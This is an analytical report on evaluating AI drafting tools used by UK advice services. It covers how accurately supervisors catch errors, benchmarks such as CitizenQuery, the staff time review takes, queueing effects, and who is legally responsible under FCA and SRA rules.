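*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes a randomised trial of this general kind. A creditor wins a default judgment when the debtor never responds, which is probably what happened to the man in Leeds. Reviewers of such judgments worked faster and more accurately with an AI assistant, and the paper suggests this may be the first study of a legal task to find substantial gains in both speed and accuracy.

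According to Sargeant, the Caddy trial randomly assigned each request to Caddy or to a supervisor under the old process. If so, advisers in the control group also had a supervisor's help, and the comparison was fairer than the government's summary suggests. i.AI may also still have answers that supervisors wrote themselves to comparable questions. Having a specialist mark these and Caddy's answers blind would be fairly cheap and reveal more about Caddy's accuracy than anything published so far.

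### Following up clients

Markers can judge whether an answer was right, but not whether the adviser explained it properly or whether the client acted on it. To find out, the service has to contact the client later. The timing depends on the problem. After a refused benefit claim, the service might ring once the appeal deadline has passed and ask whether the client appealed. After a debt call, it might wait some months and ask whether the creditor has taken further action.

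Outcomes are only a rough guide to accuracy, because a client can lose an appeal despite good advice or win one despite bad advice. Clients who have lost their homes are also harder to reach than those whose problems went away. If the service allocated clients at random, comparing those whose advisers used the tool with those whose advisers did not helps separate the tool's effect from luck. The comparison is less useful for dealing with missing outcomes from clients who cannot be reached, who may be the ones the advice harmed.

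Sargeant found no study of how AI-assisted processes in British justice settings had affected the people whose cases went through them. A team including Southwark Council and King's College London expects results in spring 2027 from an ongoing randomised trial of Housing Helper, a chatbot that gives people housing advice and drafts letters for them.

Asking staff whether they noticed any mistakes is much easier but much less useful. When the Department for Business and Trade trialled Microsoft's Copilot, 22% of respondents recalled a hallucination and 43% did not. Sargeant notes that this counts only the errors people noticed. Someone who had accepted an invented rule would have been in the 43%.

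### When experts disagree

Two competent specialists may mark the same answer differently. The British government's Consult tool sorts responses to public consultations by theme. A government press release, *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, reports its agreement with human reviewers as an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. Consult scored 0.79 and 0.82, while the reviewers scored 0.74 against one another. Sorting comments leaves more to judgement than applying benefit rules does, so advisers should agree more often than these reviewers did, though not always.

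Even a little disagreement can distort the results when most answers are right. Suppose 50 of 1,000 approved answers are wrong. A marker who catches 40 of them and mistakenly fails 5% of the 950 right ones will report about 88 errors, more than half of which are correct answers. A second marker should therefore check every failed answer, and some of those that passed, before the service publishes a figure.

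Some disagreements are about the law itself. If specialists cannot agree whether an email counts as a signed acknowledgement of a debt, an unqualified yes is too confident, even if a court might eventually agree with it. The service could mark such questions as unsettled and expect drafts to mention the doubt.

### Answers that are correct but incomplete

For *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026), four American lawyers reviewed chatbot conversations about immigration, foreclosure and personal injury. They judged separately whether the chatbot had presented and applied the law accurately and whether its response met the standards of legal practice. Separating the two is sensible because an answer can contain nothing false and still be poor advice.

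An omission makes an answer wrong if the client would act differently knowing the missing fact. A debt answer that leaves out an online budgeting tool is still usable. But if the client has signed an acknowledgement of the debt, an answer that leaves out its effect is as harmful as a false one.

A published accuracy figure means little unless readers know how the markers scored answers that were true but left out something important. GOV.UK Chat is a government assistant that answers the public's questions using guidance on the government's website. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) puts its accuracy at 90%, up from 76% at first, as judged by subject experts and automated tools. If a tool gave false answers 5% of the time and left out something important another 10% of the time, its accuracy would be 95% if markers counted the incomplete answers as accurate and 85% if they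 did not.

### CitizenQuery-UK, a test without a reviewer

One way to count omissions is to compare an answer, fact by fact, with a reference answer. Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) used this method in *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* to test 11 language models on up to 7,355 questions. The questions came from a set of 22,066 that a language model had written, with reference answers, from 2,781 pages of the government's website. Each was written for an imaginary person with a given age, income and nation. The models answered from memory, without searching the website, and no person reviewed the answers before a small language model marked them.

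The marking model split each answer into separate claims and the expected answer into separate facts. If a model makes C claims, S of which the expected answer supports, and the expected answer contains K facts, then:

precision P = S / C

recall R = S / K, up to a maximum of 1

score = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose the expected answer for the man in Leeds has four facts, including the effect of a signed acknowledgement. A draft that omits this effect but gives the other three facts correctly and adds nothing has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.75 and a score of about 0.86. When the models had no sample answers to copy, 10 of the 11 averaged less than this. The man could still lose his case by relying on the draft, so a high average score does not guarantee that the answers are safe to use.

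Average scores ran from 0.75 to 0.87, but most answers were better than the averages suggest. ChatGPT 5.2 had an average of 0.81 and a median of 0.96, roughly what would result if 85% of its answers scored 0.96 and the other 15% scored zero. Models declined to answer at most 1.4% of the time. If a drafting tool behaved the same way, a supervisor would see mostly excellent drafts, with an occasional very bad one written just as confidently.

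The scores need some caution because the marking model was one of the 11 models under test, and a true claim counted as unsupported if the expected answer did not include it. Majithia and colleagues checked samples of the questions and the marking by hand and found the marking close to human judgement. But recall counts supported claims without checking that they cover different facts, so a long answer can get credit several times for repeating one fact.

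The results are also weak evidence about tools that search an approved source list. Sargeant describes one that is closer to debt advice, the Insolvency Bot, which retrieves material on insolvency law in England and Wales. Its best version scored 55%, against 21% for GPT-4 on its own. Sargeant takes this to mean that the bot answers incorrectly nearly half the time, but many partly correct answers could also produce an average score of 55%.

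### How much an error matters

An error rate is a poor guide to harm if it counts every mistake equally. A wrong phone number wastes ten minutes of a client's time, but a client given the wrong deadline for a benefit appeal, usually one month from the notice of the reconsidered decision, may lose the benefit.

The Open Data Institute, a British research organisation that led the work on CitizenQuery-UK, gives examples of wrong answers from the test. According to one model, Guardian's Allowance, a benefit for people bringing up a child whose parents have died, was only for guardians of a child who had died. Someone who believed this would probably never claim. According to another, adding an ex-partner's name to a birth certificate always required a court order, an error that could lead to needless stress and expense. A third model's answer to a pregnant woman was that she could get the Sure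 Start Maternity Grant in Scotland, where it is not available. She would probably find out when she applied, but by then she might have less time left to claim the Scottish equivalent.

A service could sort errors into those that only waste time, those that cost money but can be put right, and those that cannot be undone. It should then calculate the released error rate for each group, because supervisors may be better at catching some kinds than others. In the 15% example, supervisors passed 120 of 300 wrong drafts. Suppose 50 of the 300 had errors that could not be undone. If supervisors passed 30 of these, nearly 4% of released answers would contain such an error; if they passed ten, just over 1% would. The overall released error rate would be 15% in both cases.

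Averages can also hide which clients get wrong answers. Sargeant cites an Australian tool that sorts requests for free legal help by area of law. Its F1 score was 0.67 overall but only 0.54 for older people, and the difference remained in the areas of law where the tool did best. A tool that drafts advice could have the same weakness, and a service would discover it only by breaking down its results by type of client.

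### What has been published

Sargeant's review, published in July 2026, covers 45 AI tools in or close to the British justice system, from court transcription to advice chatbots. Only seven have a publicly available evaluation. Another has one in progress, and 37 have none, including most of the tools already in use. The government carried out three of the seven evaluations, all on its own tools. Three others were academic, and a vendor commissioned the last. Some organisations may have tested their tools privately, but outsiders cannot check the results.

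Developers describe 17 of the tools as having a person review the output. Ten have no such review, and it is unclear whether the other 18 do. Sargeant found no British evaluation of a tool in use that examined whether human oversight was effective, so none of the 17 has a published miss rate.

The Home Office came closer than most to measuring accuracy when it tested a tool that summarises asylum interviews. Specialists read every summary before caseworkers could use it, and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. The Home Office's quality assurance system also checked a sample of the asylum decisions, and about the same share passed whether or not caseworkers had used the tool. This is reassuring about the process as a whole, although caseworkers could still read the full transcript, which may have kept bad summaries from affecting their decisions. But 23% of users were not fully confident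 in the summaries, and nobody has published how many faulty ones the specialists missed.

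## What review costs in time

Every safeguard against missed errors, from opening the cited page to having a second person read the draft, takes time. Advice services became interested in drafting tools because they had too few staff, so it matters a great deal whether checking a draft takes less time than answering the question without one.

### Where the minutes go

Suppose the adviser helping the man in Leeds has a tool like Caddy, with a supervisor who approves each draft. The time between her question and the approved answer can have six parts:

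| Step | What happens | Whose time it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Asking | The adviser types the question and the client's facts | The adviser's |
| Waiting | The query sits until a supervisor is free | The client's, and the adviser's if she stays on the line |
| Reading | The supervisor reads the question and the draft | The supervisor's |
| Checking the source | She opens the cited page and looks for exceptions | The supervisor's |
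| Editing | She corrects the draft or adds to it | The supervisor's |
| Rewriting | She rejects the draft and writes her own answer | The supervisor's |

The tool writes the first draft, but this gives the supervisor more to read. Asking the question may also take longer. A supervisor who knows the adviser can often work from "old card debt, no contact since 2018, can they sue?", but the adviser has to type out the facts for a model.

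Clients' waiting time should be counted separately from staff time. If the adviser promises to ring the client back, the wait costs the service almost nothing, but if she keeps him on the line, the service pays for her time while he waits. Published figures often combine the two. Caddy's four-minute turnaround, for instance, covers drafting, checking and returning the answer, so the supervisor's share of that time is unknown.

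### The break-even condition

Drafting saves staff time if

c + sE + tR < U

where c is the average time to check a draft (reading it and opening the source), s is the share of drafts that need editing, E is the average time an edit takes, t is the share that need rewriting, R is the time a rewrite takes, and U is the average time to write an answer unaided. Any extra time that advisers spend typing their questions belongs on the left as well.

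Suppose a supervisor can answer a typical question unaided in six minutes. With the tool, she edits one draft in ten, which takes two minutes, and rewrites another one in ten, which takes six. Edits and rewrites then take an average of 0.8 minutes per draft, so the tool saves time as long as she checks each draft in under 5.2 minutes. If each check takes three minutes, she saves 2.2 minutes a question. But if she had to rewrite half of the drafts, the tool would no longer save time with three-minute checks.

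The condition is generous to the tool because it leaves out mistakes that come back. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, a mathematical model of people checking AI drafts, include this later work in the cost. In their model, the probability that a draft still contains an error after r minutes of checking is

p(r) = p∞ + (p0 − p∞)e^(−κr)

Here p0 is the probability of an error before anyone checks the answer, p∞ is the probability that remains however long the reviewer checks, and κ is the reviewer's skill. Each extra minute of checking catches fewer errors than the one before.

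Suppose, using invented figures, that 30% of drafts are wrong, a third of those have errors that the supervisor cannot find by reading (such as the missing court judgment in Leeds), and κ is 0.5 per minute. Two minutes of checking per draft leave 17% of drafts wrong, four minutes leave 13%, and six leave 11%. If each missed error adds 30 minutes of staff work later, total staff time is lowest when the supervisor checks each draft for about 2.2 minutes, although one answer in six would still be wrong.

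Many clients who get a wrong answer never come back, and those mistakes take up no further staff time. If only a third of these clients returned, an error would take up ten minutes of staff time on average, and not checking at all would use the least staff time. A service therefore has to decide how carefully to check based on the harm that errors do to clients, rather than on the break-even condition, and then see whether the tool still saves time.

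### National Debtline's letters

The most useful figures from debt advice come from two pilots at National Debtline, which the Money Advice Trust runs. After a call, the client gets a "confirmation of advice" letter setting out the adviser's advice and the next steps. Money Advice Trust's *MaPS Transformation Grant* (2026), a short presentation, describes how the charity had a model draft these letters from the call transcript and the client's record. The charity also gave the model a "gold standard" letter, FCA guidelines and MaPS's quality standards.

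Advisers called up each draft by entering the client's reference number, then answered four questions about it. They also rated it green (fine to send), amber (fixable in less than two to three minutes) or red (unsuitable even with a quick edit). The two pilots covered 191 and 370 letters, with 20 advisers in each.

| Advisers' answers | Pilot 1 | Pilot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The letter repeated the advice correctly | 72.8% | 81.1% |
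| Something was missing | 13.2% | 13.2% |
| Something was there that should not have been | 39.8% | 25.4% |
| Some of the language was inaccurate or confusing | 28.9% | 27.0% |
| No problem on any of the four questions | 34.6% | 46.2% |

In the presentation's headline result, more than 45% of the letters were ready to send unchanged and a further 47% needed edits of under two to three minutes. The presentation also gives ratings of 48.1% green, 44.6% amber and 7.3% red, without identifying which pilot they cover. The difference between the two sets of figures is too small to matter.

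In the second pilot, 18.9% of the letters misreported the advice, yet advisers are reported to have rated only 7.3% of letters red. If those ratings come from the same pilot, at least 11.6% of letters misreported the advice and were still rated amber or green. Most of these were probably amber, because an adviser can correct a wrong payment date in seconds once she notices it. To notice it, she has to compare the whole letter with what she remembers of the call, but the pilots' time estimates cover only the editing.

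These advisers were judging letters about advice they themselves had given, so they were better placed than a supervisor who had not heard the call. But they checked only whether the letter matched the call, not whether the advice was right.

Whether the tool saves time also depends on what it replaces. According to Money Advice Trust, the current letters are automated and go out when the call ends. No adviser seems to write them, so U in the break-even condition is close to zero, and a drafting tool with human review would produce a better letter but add adviser time. According to Joseph, feedback from across the sector has been that such letters can be too long, too complex and too generic, so the improvement may well be worth the extra time.

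The average cost per letter depends on some figures that nobody has published:

| | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Letters ready to send | 48.1% | Published |
| Letters needing a short edit | 44.6% | Published |
| Letters needing a rewrite | 7.3% | Published, as letters rated red |
| Checking each letter | 3 minutes | Assumed |
| Making a short edit | 2.5 minutes | Assumed, from "less than 2-3 minutes" |
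| Rewriting a letter | 15 minutes | Assumed |

The average time per letter is 3 + (0.446 × 2.5) + (0.073 × 15), or about 5.2 minutes. Checking takes three of those minutes, so the average depends more on how carefully advisers read than on the share of green letters. If advisers skim each letter in one minute, the average falls to 3.2 minutes. If they keep the three-minute check but send the old automated letter whenever the draft is red, it falls to 4.1 minutes.

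The new letter takes about five more minutes of an adviser's time than the automated one, and about ten fewer than a personal letter written by hand, assuming that takes 15 minutes (again an assumed figure). Money Advice Trust is making the second comparison when it calls this level of personalisation otherwise "prohibitively costly". Both comparisons are fair, but only the first shows how advisers' workload at National Debtline would change.

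The service might recover the time if clearer letters led to fewer repeat calls. If a repeat call takes 20 minutes, the new letters would have to prevent about one call for every four letters. The charity acknowledges that it has only assumed that clarity and next steps improve outcomes, and it plans to test the two kinds of letter on clients.

### Drafted replies to patients

Hospitals have timed the checking of AI drafts more often than advice services have, usually with doctors who answer written questions from patients. The newest study, *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* (Takayama, Sado and colleagues, 2026), is a small randomised trial in Kyoto in which 17 doctors wrote discharge summaries and referrals for imaginary patients. In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine Indian eye doctors answered common questions about cataract surgery,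 some from scratch and some by editing drafts.

Two larger studies followed doctors and other staff at work. *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* (NYU Tandon) reports on more than 55,000 patient messages in New York. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) examines 919 replies at a Dutch hospital.

| Study | Task | Without using a draft | Using a draft |
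|---|---|---|---|
| Takayama and colleagues | Long summary | About 446 seconds | 59 seconds less |
| Takayama and colleagues | Short referral | About 170 seconds | 53 seconds more |
| Sharma and colleagues | Answer to a common question | 52 seconds | 28 seconds |
| NYU Tandon | Reply to a patient | 355 seconds | 331 seconds |
| Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues | Reply to a patient | 157 seconds | 153 seconds |

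The two differences in the Kyoto trial and the four-second difference in the Dutch study were not statistically significant. The Kyoto pattern still makes sense, because a doctor has to check even a short draft against the patient's record, which leaves less time to save when the document would have taken only three minutes to write. Most answers to advisers' questions are short, so the same may apply to them.

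In the Dutch study, reading used up the time that doctors saved on writing. Doctors who kept a reasonable part of the draft wrote their replies in 74 seconds, against 88 for those who began with a blank page, but they took 53 seconds before starting to write, against 34. The 302 replies that began from a draft the doctor then almost entirely discarded took longest, at 171 seconds. The result was similar in an earlier San Diego study, *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024), where reading time rose by about 22% and the time spent replying did not fall significantly.

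Both hospitals used models from 2023 or 2024. Better models should produce drafts that need fewer edits, but they will not make people read faster. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three doctors changed only about 8% of the text in drafted reports but did not report a significant time saving, because they still had to verify everything they were responsible for. The Los Angeles caseworkers, who had no sources to open, also had nearly the same answering times with and without a chatbot (37 and 38 seconds).

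The New York figures look better, but staff used only 19.4% of the drafts they saw. If the medians are treated as averages, a reply took about 350 seconds across used and unused drafts, five seconds less than one written from scratch. Staff who wrote from scratch had probably glanced at the draft first. If that glance took more than five seconds, the tool added more time than it saved. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication*, the abstract of the same study, reports that the software also wrote drafts for the 80% of messages that got no reply, which gave staff more to read.

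The Indian eye doctors nearly halved their time, and almost all of the saving came from drafts they left unchanged. They edited only 34 of 144 drafts, and those took 50 seconds each, about as long as writing from scratch. The averages imply that they spent about 21 seconds on each unchanged draft. The drafts were around 60 words long and would take perhaps 15 seconds to read, so the doctors had little time to consider whether the answer was right.

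One doctor let a draft say patients could wash their hair after a week, though he would have told them two, because, he said, the answer was "not completely wrong". But other doctors who marked the answers without knowing how they were written rated the edited drafts as more accurate and less harmful than the doctors' own answers. The drafts were good, and light checking did little damage. A service whose drafts are wrong more often could save as much time with much worse results.

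Sharma and colleagues also had doctors tell the model what to change instead of editing the text themselves. Each corrected draft took 85 seconds and an average of 2.6 instructions, since the doctors had to check every new version. A supervisor who wants to add one sentence about court judgments would probably do better to type it than to ask the model to add it.

Doctors often feel that drafts help even when measurements show no time saved. In *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, a pilot at Stanford, scores for workload and emotional exhaustion improved, but reading, writing and reply times stayed the same. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found a similar mismatch across several pilots. Less tiring work is valuable in services whose staff already work unpaid hours, but asking supervisors whether the tool saves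 time will not show how many questions they can answer in a day.

### When drafting does save time

The clearest time saving in the medical research is for leaflets. In *Large language models versus expert clinicians in optimizing Chinese patient education materials*, clinicians took 5.1 minutes to review an AI-drafted leaflet and 18.5 minutes to rewrite one themselves, a saving of 72%. A leaflet gives general information, so the reviewer doesn't have to check it against one person's circumstances. An advice service might save more time by using a model to draft web pages and standard letters than by using it to draft individual answers.

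The best comparison for individual questions is an experiment at England's Department for Education, where a central team of specialists writes guidance and answers questions from regional officers, much as supervisors do for advisers. *Experimenting with generative AI to support delivery officers at DfE* describes the three-month project, which the digital agency dxw ran with the department. The specialists first commented on an AI assistant's answers to old questions, then used an improved version on new questions for a fortnight and kept a diary.

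The assistant saved no time on simple questions that people could already answer correctly from memory. It saved people search time when the answer was somewhere in a large body of guidance. It could find the national guidance that an expert needed in order to apply knowledge of local circumstances, but it could not supply that local knowledge.

In the break-even condition, U is small for a simple question because the supervisor answers from memory, while c stays about the same. A supervisor asked for the tenth time that week how long a lender has to sue can type "six years from the last payment or written acknowledgement, but check for a judgment" faster than she can read a draft. On an unusual question about student income and housing benefit, she might spend 15 minutes looking for the right paragraph, and a draft that links to it could save most of that time.

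The assistant's style also created work. The team had set it up to give authoritative answers with precise references, which suited the specialists but not the regional officers, who needed answers they could understand quickly. A later version used different voices for different parts of the answer, which spared the specialist from rewriting accurate drafts in plainer language.

dxw published no timings, and an agency that builds such tools has some interest in finding uses for them. Its finding about simple questions is more credible for that reason.

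### Shorter waits without shorter work

The French programme Services Publics+ invites people to comment online on their dealings with public services. Since late 2023, a model has drafted replies for the staff, who can change, extend or delete the text before approving and sending it. According to DITP's *L'intelligence artificielle au service des usagers et des agents* (2025), a press release from the government's public-service reform directorate, the average wait for a reply fell from 19 days to three. Among users, 68% found replies written with AI useful, against 57% for other replies.

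DINUM had earlier said the fall was from seven days to three, after two months with about 1,000 volunteer staff. It isn't clear why the starting point later became 19 days. The French social affairs inspectorate repeated the 19-day figure in a report on AI in public administration (IGAS, 2026).

These figures don't measure how long staff spend on each reply. When a reply of a few sentences takes 19 days, almost all of that time passes before anyone starts on it. The wait could fall because writing became quicker, because managers paid more attention to the backlog during the experiment, or because staff who disliked starting from a blank page stopped putting replies off. Most of the replies also respond to feedback, so an error does less harm than in debt advice and staff can reasonably check them more quickly.

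Even so, a small saving in staff time can produce a large fall in waiting, because of the way queues behave.

### The queue for a supervisor

Suppose one supervisor takes queries in the order they arrive. Queries come in at random, and the time she needs varies from one to the next. In the simplest model of such a queue,

average time to an answer = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

where capacity is the number of queries she could handle in an hour if she never stopped, and arrivals is the number that come in. The answer is in hours, and includes both the wait and the review itself. If she takes four minutes per query, her capacity is 15 an hour. With 12 arrivals an hour, the average is 1/3 of an hour, or 20 minutes. If she takes three minutes, her capacity is 20 and the average is 1/8 of an hour, or 7.5 minutes.

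| Review time | Capacity per hour | Share of her time in use | Average time to an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 20 | 60% | 7.5 minutes |
| 3.5 minutes | 17.1 | 70% | 11.7 minutes |
| 4 minutes | 15 | 80% | 20 minutes |
| 4.5 minutes | 13.3 | 90% | 45 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 12 | 100% | The queue keeps growing |

A tool that saves one minute of review per draft takes 12.5 minutes off the average time to an answer. In every hour, the supervisor gains 12 minutes, and the advisers gain up to 150 minutes between them if they all stay on the line with their clients. Half a minute of extra checking per draft would raise that average from 20 minutes to 45.

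Sharing supervisors between offices can reduce delays as much as quicker checking. If two offices each have one supervisor who takes four minutes per check and receives 12 queries an hour, combining their queues cuts the average turnaround from 20 minutes to about 11. Both supervisors then need to know the other office's subjects.

Real queues differ from this model in several ways. Debt calls bunch together on Monday mornings, supervisors take breaks, and urgent eviction cases go to the front. Some drafts also need much more work than the rest. Bartolucci and Vivo show that a tool can lower the average time per task and still lengthen the queue, because a few very long tasks hold up everyone behind them.

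Suppose a supervisor without a tool takes exactly four minutes per query, and 12 queries arrive each hour. Queries then wait eight minutes on average before she starts on them. With a tool, 90% of drafts take her two minutes, but the other 10% take 20 because she has to find missing facts or correct an earlier mistake. Her average time per query falls from 4 minutes to 3.8, but the average wait rises from eight minutes to about 18. A service could avoid some of this by sending difficult cases to a different supervisor so that they don't hold up the queue.

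An overloaded service also has to use the tool for enough of its queries. If a supervisor takes six minutes per query unaided and gets 12 queries an hour, she has 72 minutes of work for every hour. If the tool cuts the time per query to four minutes, including later corrections, she must use it for more than half of her queries before her queue stops growing.

### When reviewing becomes the bottleneck

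Some people expect AI to move the bottleneck in legal help from drafting to expert review. Stanford Law School's *New Tech-Powered Ways to Get People Legal Help* describes a hypothetical clinic where software interviews clients and drafts their court documents beforehand. A lawyer then spends 20 minutes with each client reviewing and adapting the documents, instead of two hours drafting them, and the clinic serves 50 to 100 people in the time it once took to serve ten.

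The essay's example of such a clinic, which it presents as fictional, has two lawyers and sees 70 tenants on a Friday. In an eight-hour day with no breaks, the lawyers would have less than 14 minutes for each tenant, well short of the 20 that the essay allows for review. This may be feasible because a paralegal does some of the work, but the clinic has already shortened the lawyers' review to fit the number of people waiting.

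The claim is only partly right for advice services. Supervisors were the bottleneck at Citizens Advice before Caddy existed, and the tool changed what they did with each question. At National Debtline, human review would create a bottleneck where automated letters had none. The claim best fits services like the imagined clinic, where the experts who now check drafts used to write everything.

The best evidence on how checking changes when drafts multiply comes from software development. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose technology chief had told them to double their output with AI. A colleague normally reviews and signs off each change before it goes into the product. After ten months, the number of changes per developer had nearly doubled, and so had the load on each reviewer. Automated tools soon reviewed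 more changes than people did, and a growing share of the remaining human reviews were approvals without comment.

The share of changes that the company had to reverse or repair did not rise. Perhaps the reviewers had been checking more than they needed to, the automated reviews made up the difference, or some faults had not surfaced yet. This offers limited reassurance to an advice service, because the people who can fix faulty software tend to see it fail, while a client given the wrong deadline may never contact the service again. The study also covers only one company, which was unusually keen on AI, and its developers chose when to start using the tools.

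Bartolucci and Vivo explain why even a conscientious reviewer can reasonably check less when there is a queue. Each minute spent on one draft delays everyone behind it, so the longer the queue, the more total waiting that minute adds. In their model, the best policy under pressure is to let more low-risk and medium-risk drafts through unread and to spend less time even on the risky ones. The result is theoretical and assumes that the reviewer can tell which drafts are risky. Earlier experiments with caseworkers suggest that people are poor at this.

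Quicker answers may also attract more questions. An adviser who knows that a reply takes 20 minutes will look up a simple rule herself, but if it takes 7.5 minutes she may ask instead. If questions rose from 12 to 17 an hour, the average reply would again take 20 minutes, even though the supervisor had cut her review time to three minutes. The supervisor would also be checking five more drafts an hour and spending less time on each than before.

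A service that tracks only waiting times cannot tell whether they fell for a good reason or a bad one. The average wait drops from 20 minutes to 7.5 whether the supervisor saves a minute per review because the layout is clearer or because she has stopped opening the source. To tell the difference, the service could log how long each review takes and plant known errors in drafts on its busiest mornings as well as its quiet afternoons.

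## Who is responsible for an approved answer

Suppose the supervisor approves the draft, and the man in Leeds ignores the collection firm because he believes it is too late for the firm to sue. The firm already has its court judgment, so it sends bailiffs, and he now owes their fees on top of the £2,400. He cannot sue the model, because AI systems have no legal personality. He can complain about the adviser who spoke to him, the supervisor who approved the answer, or the service that employs them both.

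### What a signature commits people to

In English law, an organisation generally owes a duty of reasonable care to anyone it advises knowing that they will rely on the advice. The House of Lords established this in *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964). Giving the advice for free is no defence, and in *Padden v Bevan Ashford* (2011) the Court of Appeal found a law firm negligent in advice it had not charged for. A court would ask whether a reasonably competent adviser could have given the man in Leeds that answer, and it would matter very little who or what wrote the first draft.

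The service would normally pay any compensation, because employers are liable for negligence at work by their staff and often by their volunteers. The supervisor who signed off the answer therefore seldom has to pay, but her signature makes her answerable to her manager and, if she is a solicitor, to her professional regulator.

Services should write down what a supervisor's signature means. A sensible definition is that the supervisor has read the question and the draft, checked the draft's statements of law against the source, and considers the answer right for the facts she was given. She cannot guarantee that the facts are complete, though a competent supervisor would ask about an obvious gap.

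| Who | What they answer for | In the Leeds case |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Gathering the facts and explaining the answer | Asking whether a court has already ruled |
| Supervisor | The law in the draft, and obvious gaps in the facts | Asking about a judgment before approving a draft on time limits |
| Service | The tool, the source list, training and workload | Making the tool ask about judgments in every old debt case |
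| Software supplier | Whatever its contract with the service promises | Usually nothing owed directly to the client |

With self-approval, the adviser takes on the supervisor's part as well as her own. The service's part stays the same.

### Debt advice as a regulated activity

Advising someone on how to deal with a debt under a credit agreement is "debt counselling", a regulated activity under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. Anyone who does it as a business needs the FCA's authorisation or an exemption, and giving the advice for free does not in itself exempt a charity. The FCA's rules on debt advice, in chapter 8 of its consumer credit sourcebook, require advice to suit the client's circumstances and to be based on a sufficiently full assessment of their finances. Even if a supervisor approves it, a draft that states the six-year rule correctly could break both requirements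 if nobody has explored the client's circumstances.

The activity covers credit debts, so it includes the credit card debt in Leeds but not the council tax debt in Dundee. The man in Leeds can take his complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free. The woman in Dundee would probably have to use the charity's own complaints procedure or go to court. Benefits advice has no equivalent regulator. A helpline can use the same tool and supervisor for all three subjects, but its clients' routes to redress will differ by subject.

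Two broader FCA regimes also apply. The Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for their customers. The Senior Managers Regime makes named individuals responsible for parts of a firm's business and requires them to take "reasonable steps" to prevent breaches of the rules. A lighter version of this regime applies to small charities. The supervisor who signs drafts is rarely one of these individuals, so the person who has to explain an inadequate checking system under this regime is usually much more senior.

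### The Mills Review and the FCA's response

The FCA's board asked one of its executive directors to examine how AI might change retail financial services by 2030. Mills (2026), in *The Mills Review*, published in July, concluded that the existing framework remains sound but will come under strain as people hand over more of the work. He describes five roles for the human:

- As an operator, she uses AI as a tool.
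- As a collaborator, she plans and acts together with it.
- With AI as a consultant, she receives its recommendation and decides for herself.
- As an approver, she authorises actions that the AI has prepared.
- As an observer, she monitors AI that acts on its own within limits.

Mills thinks the Senior Managers Regime works well for the first three roles, although a person who receives recommendations may need to challenge them effectively. Oversight becomes harder when the person is an approver, and it will probably be difficult to show that an observer had meaningful control.

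A supervisor who signs off an answer may be acting as a consultant or as an approver, depending on how she checks it. If she works out what the answer depends on, opens the source and adds a sentence about court judgments, she is making her own decision with the model's help. A supervisor who clicks a thumbs-up button after 20 seconds is authorising something the model prepared. The software and the written procedure can be identical in both cases, so a service cannot tell from its procedure alone which role its supervisors have.

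Mills made seven recommendations to the FCA's board, which is free to reject them. Two matter most for advice services. The FCA should clarify how the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime apply as AI takes on more, including how managers can show they took reasonable steps. It should also review, within three to six months (early January 2027 at the latest), how people use general-purpose chatbots for financial matters, including debt, and whether these tools should stay unregulated. People with debts are among the heaviest users. In the survey for the review, 45% of those who had looked for debt advice used AI, according to Marchant (2026), in *FCA*.

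The FCA responded in October. It is building six of the seven recommendations into its current work, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026), but will not create the public financial guidance tool that Mills proposed. On 19 October it also published the examples in its *AI in financial services* (2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) explains that these cover tools staff use to support their decisions, whether a firm built or bought them. The examples therefore clearly cover a drafting tool in a regulated debt charity.

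The examples add no new rules. Firms remain responsible for outcomes when they use AI, and the FCA wants human oversight to be more than a box-ticking exercise, according to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*. Some firms had installed tools before working out who was accountable, so nobody had a clear route for raising problems. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) takes the view that a firm cannot pass responsibility to its software supplier either.

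None of this specifies how long a debt charity's supervisor should spend on a draft, or how many wrong drafts she may miss before her manager has failed to take reasonable steps. Rundle (2026), in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, complained that the findings do little to clarify what the FCA expects. He is a law firm partner, and lawyers tend to want more detailed rules than regulators do, but his complaint is fair here. Citizens Advice, in *Review into the long-term impact of AI on retail financial services*, its response to Mills's consultation, had asked for clear rules on the standards and processes that firms need before they use AI in advice. The charity gives regulated debt advice itself, so it would have had to follow those rules.

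### Solicitors, law centres and immigration advisers

Anyone may give most kinds of legal advice in England and Wales. For example, a volunteer with no qualifications may lawfully tell a tenant what her rights are. Parliament has reserved a short list of activities, such as conducting litigation and speaking for a client in most courts, for authorised people.

Law centres are charities that employ solicitors and caseworkers to give free legal help. Under the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) code of conduct, a solicitor who supervises others must do so effectively and remains personally accountable for the work done through them. If a caseworker uses a model to draft an answer, the supervising solicitor is accountable for that answer, even if the law centre's procedure lets the caseworker approve it. The SRA applied the same principle when it authorised Garfield.Law, a firm built around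 automated debt recovery, and held named solicitors responsible for the system's output.

Immigration is the main exception to open access. Under the Immigration and Asylum Act 1999, only qualified people and those they supervise may give immigration advice, and it is a crime for anyone else to do so. Most advisers who are not lawyers register with the Immigration Advice Authority at one of three levels. The lowest covers straightforward applications, and advisers must register at a higher level to handle asylum claims.

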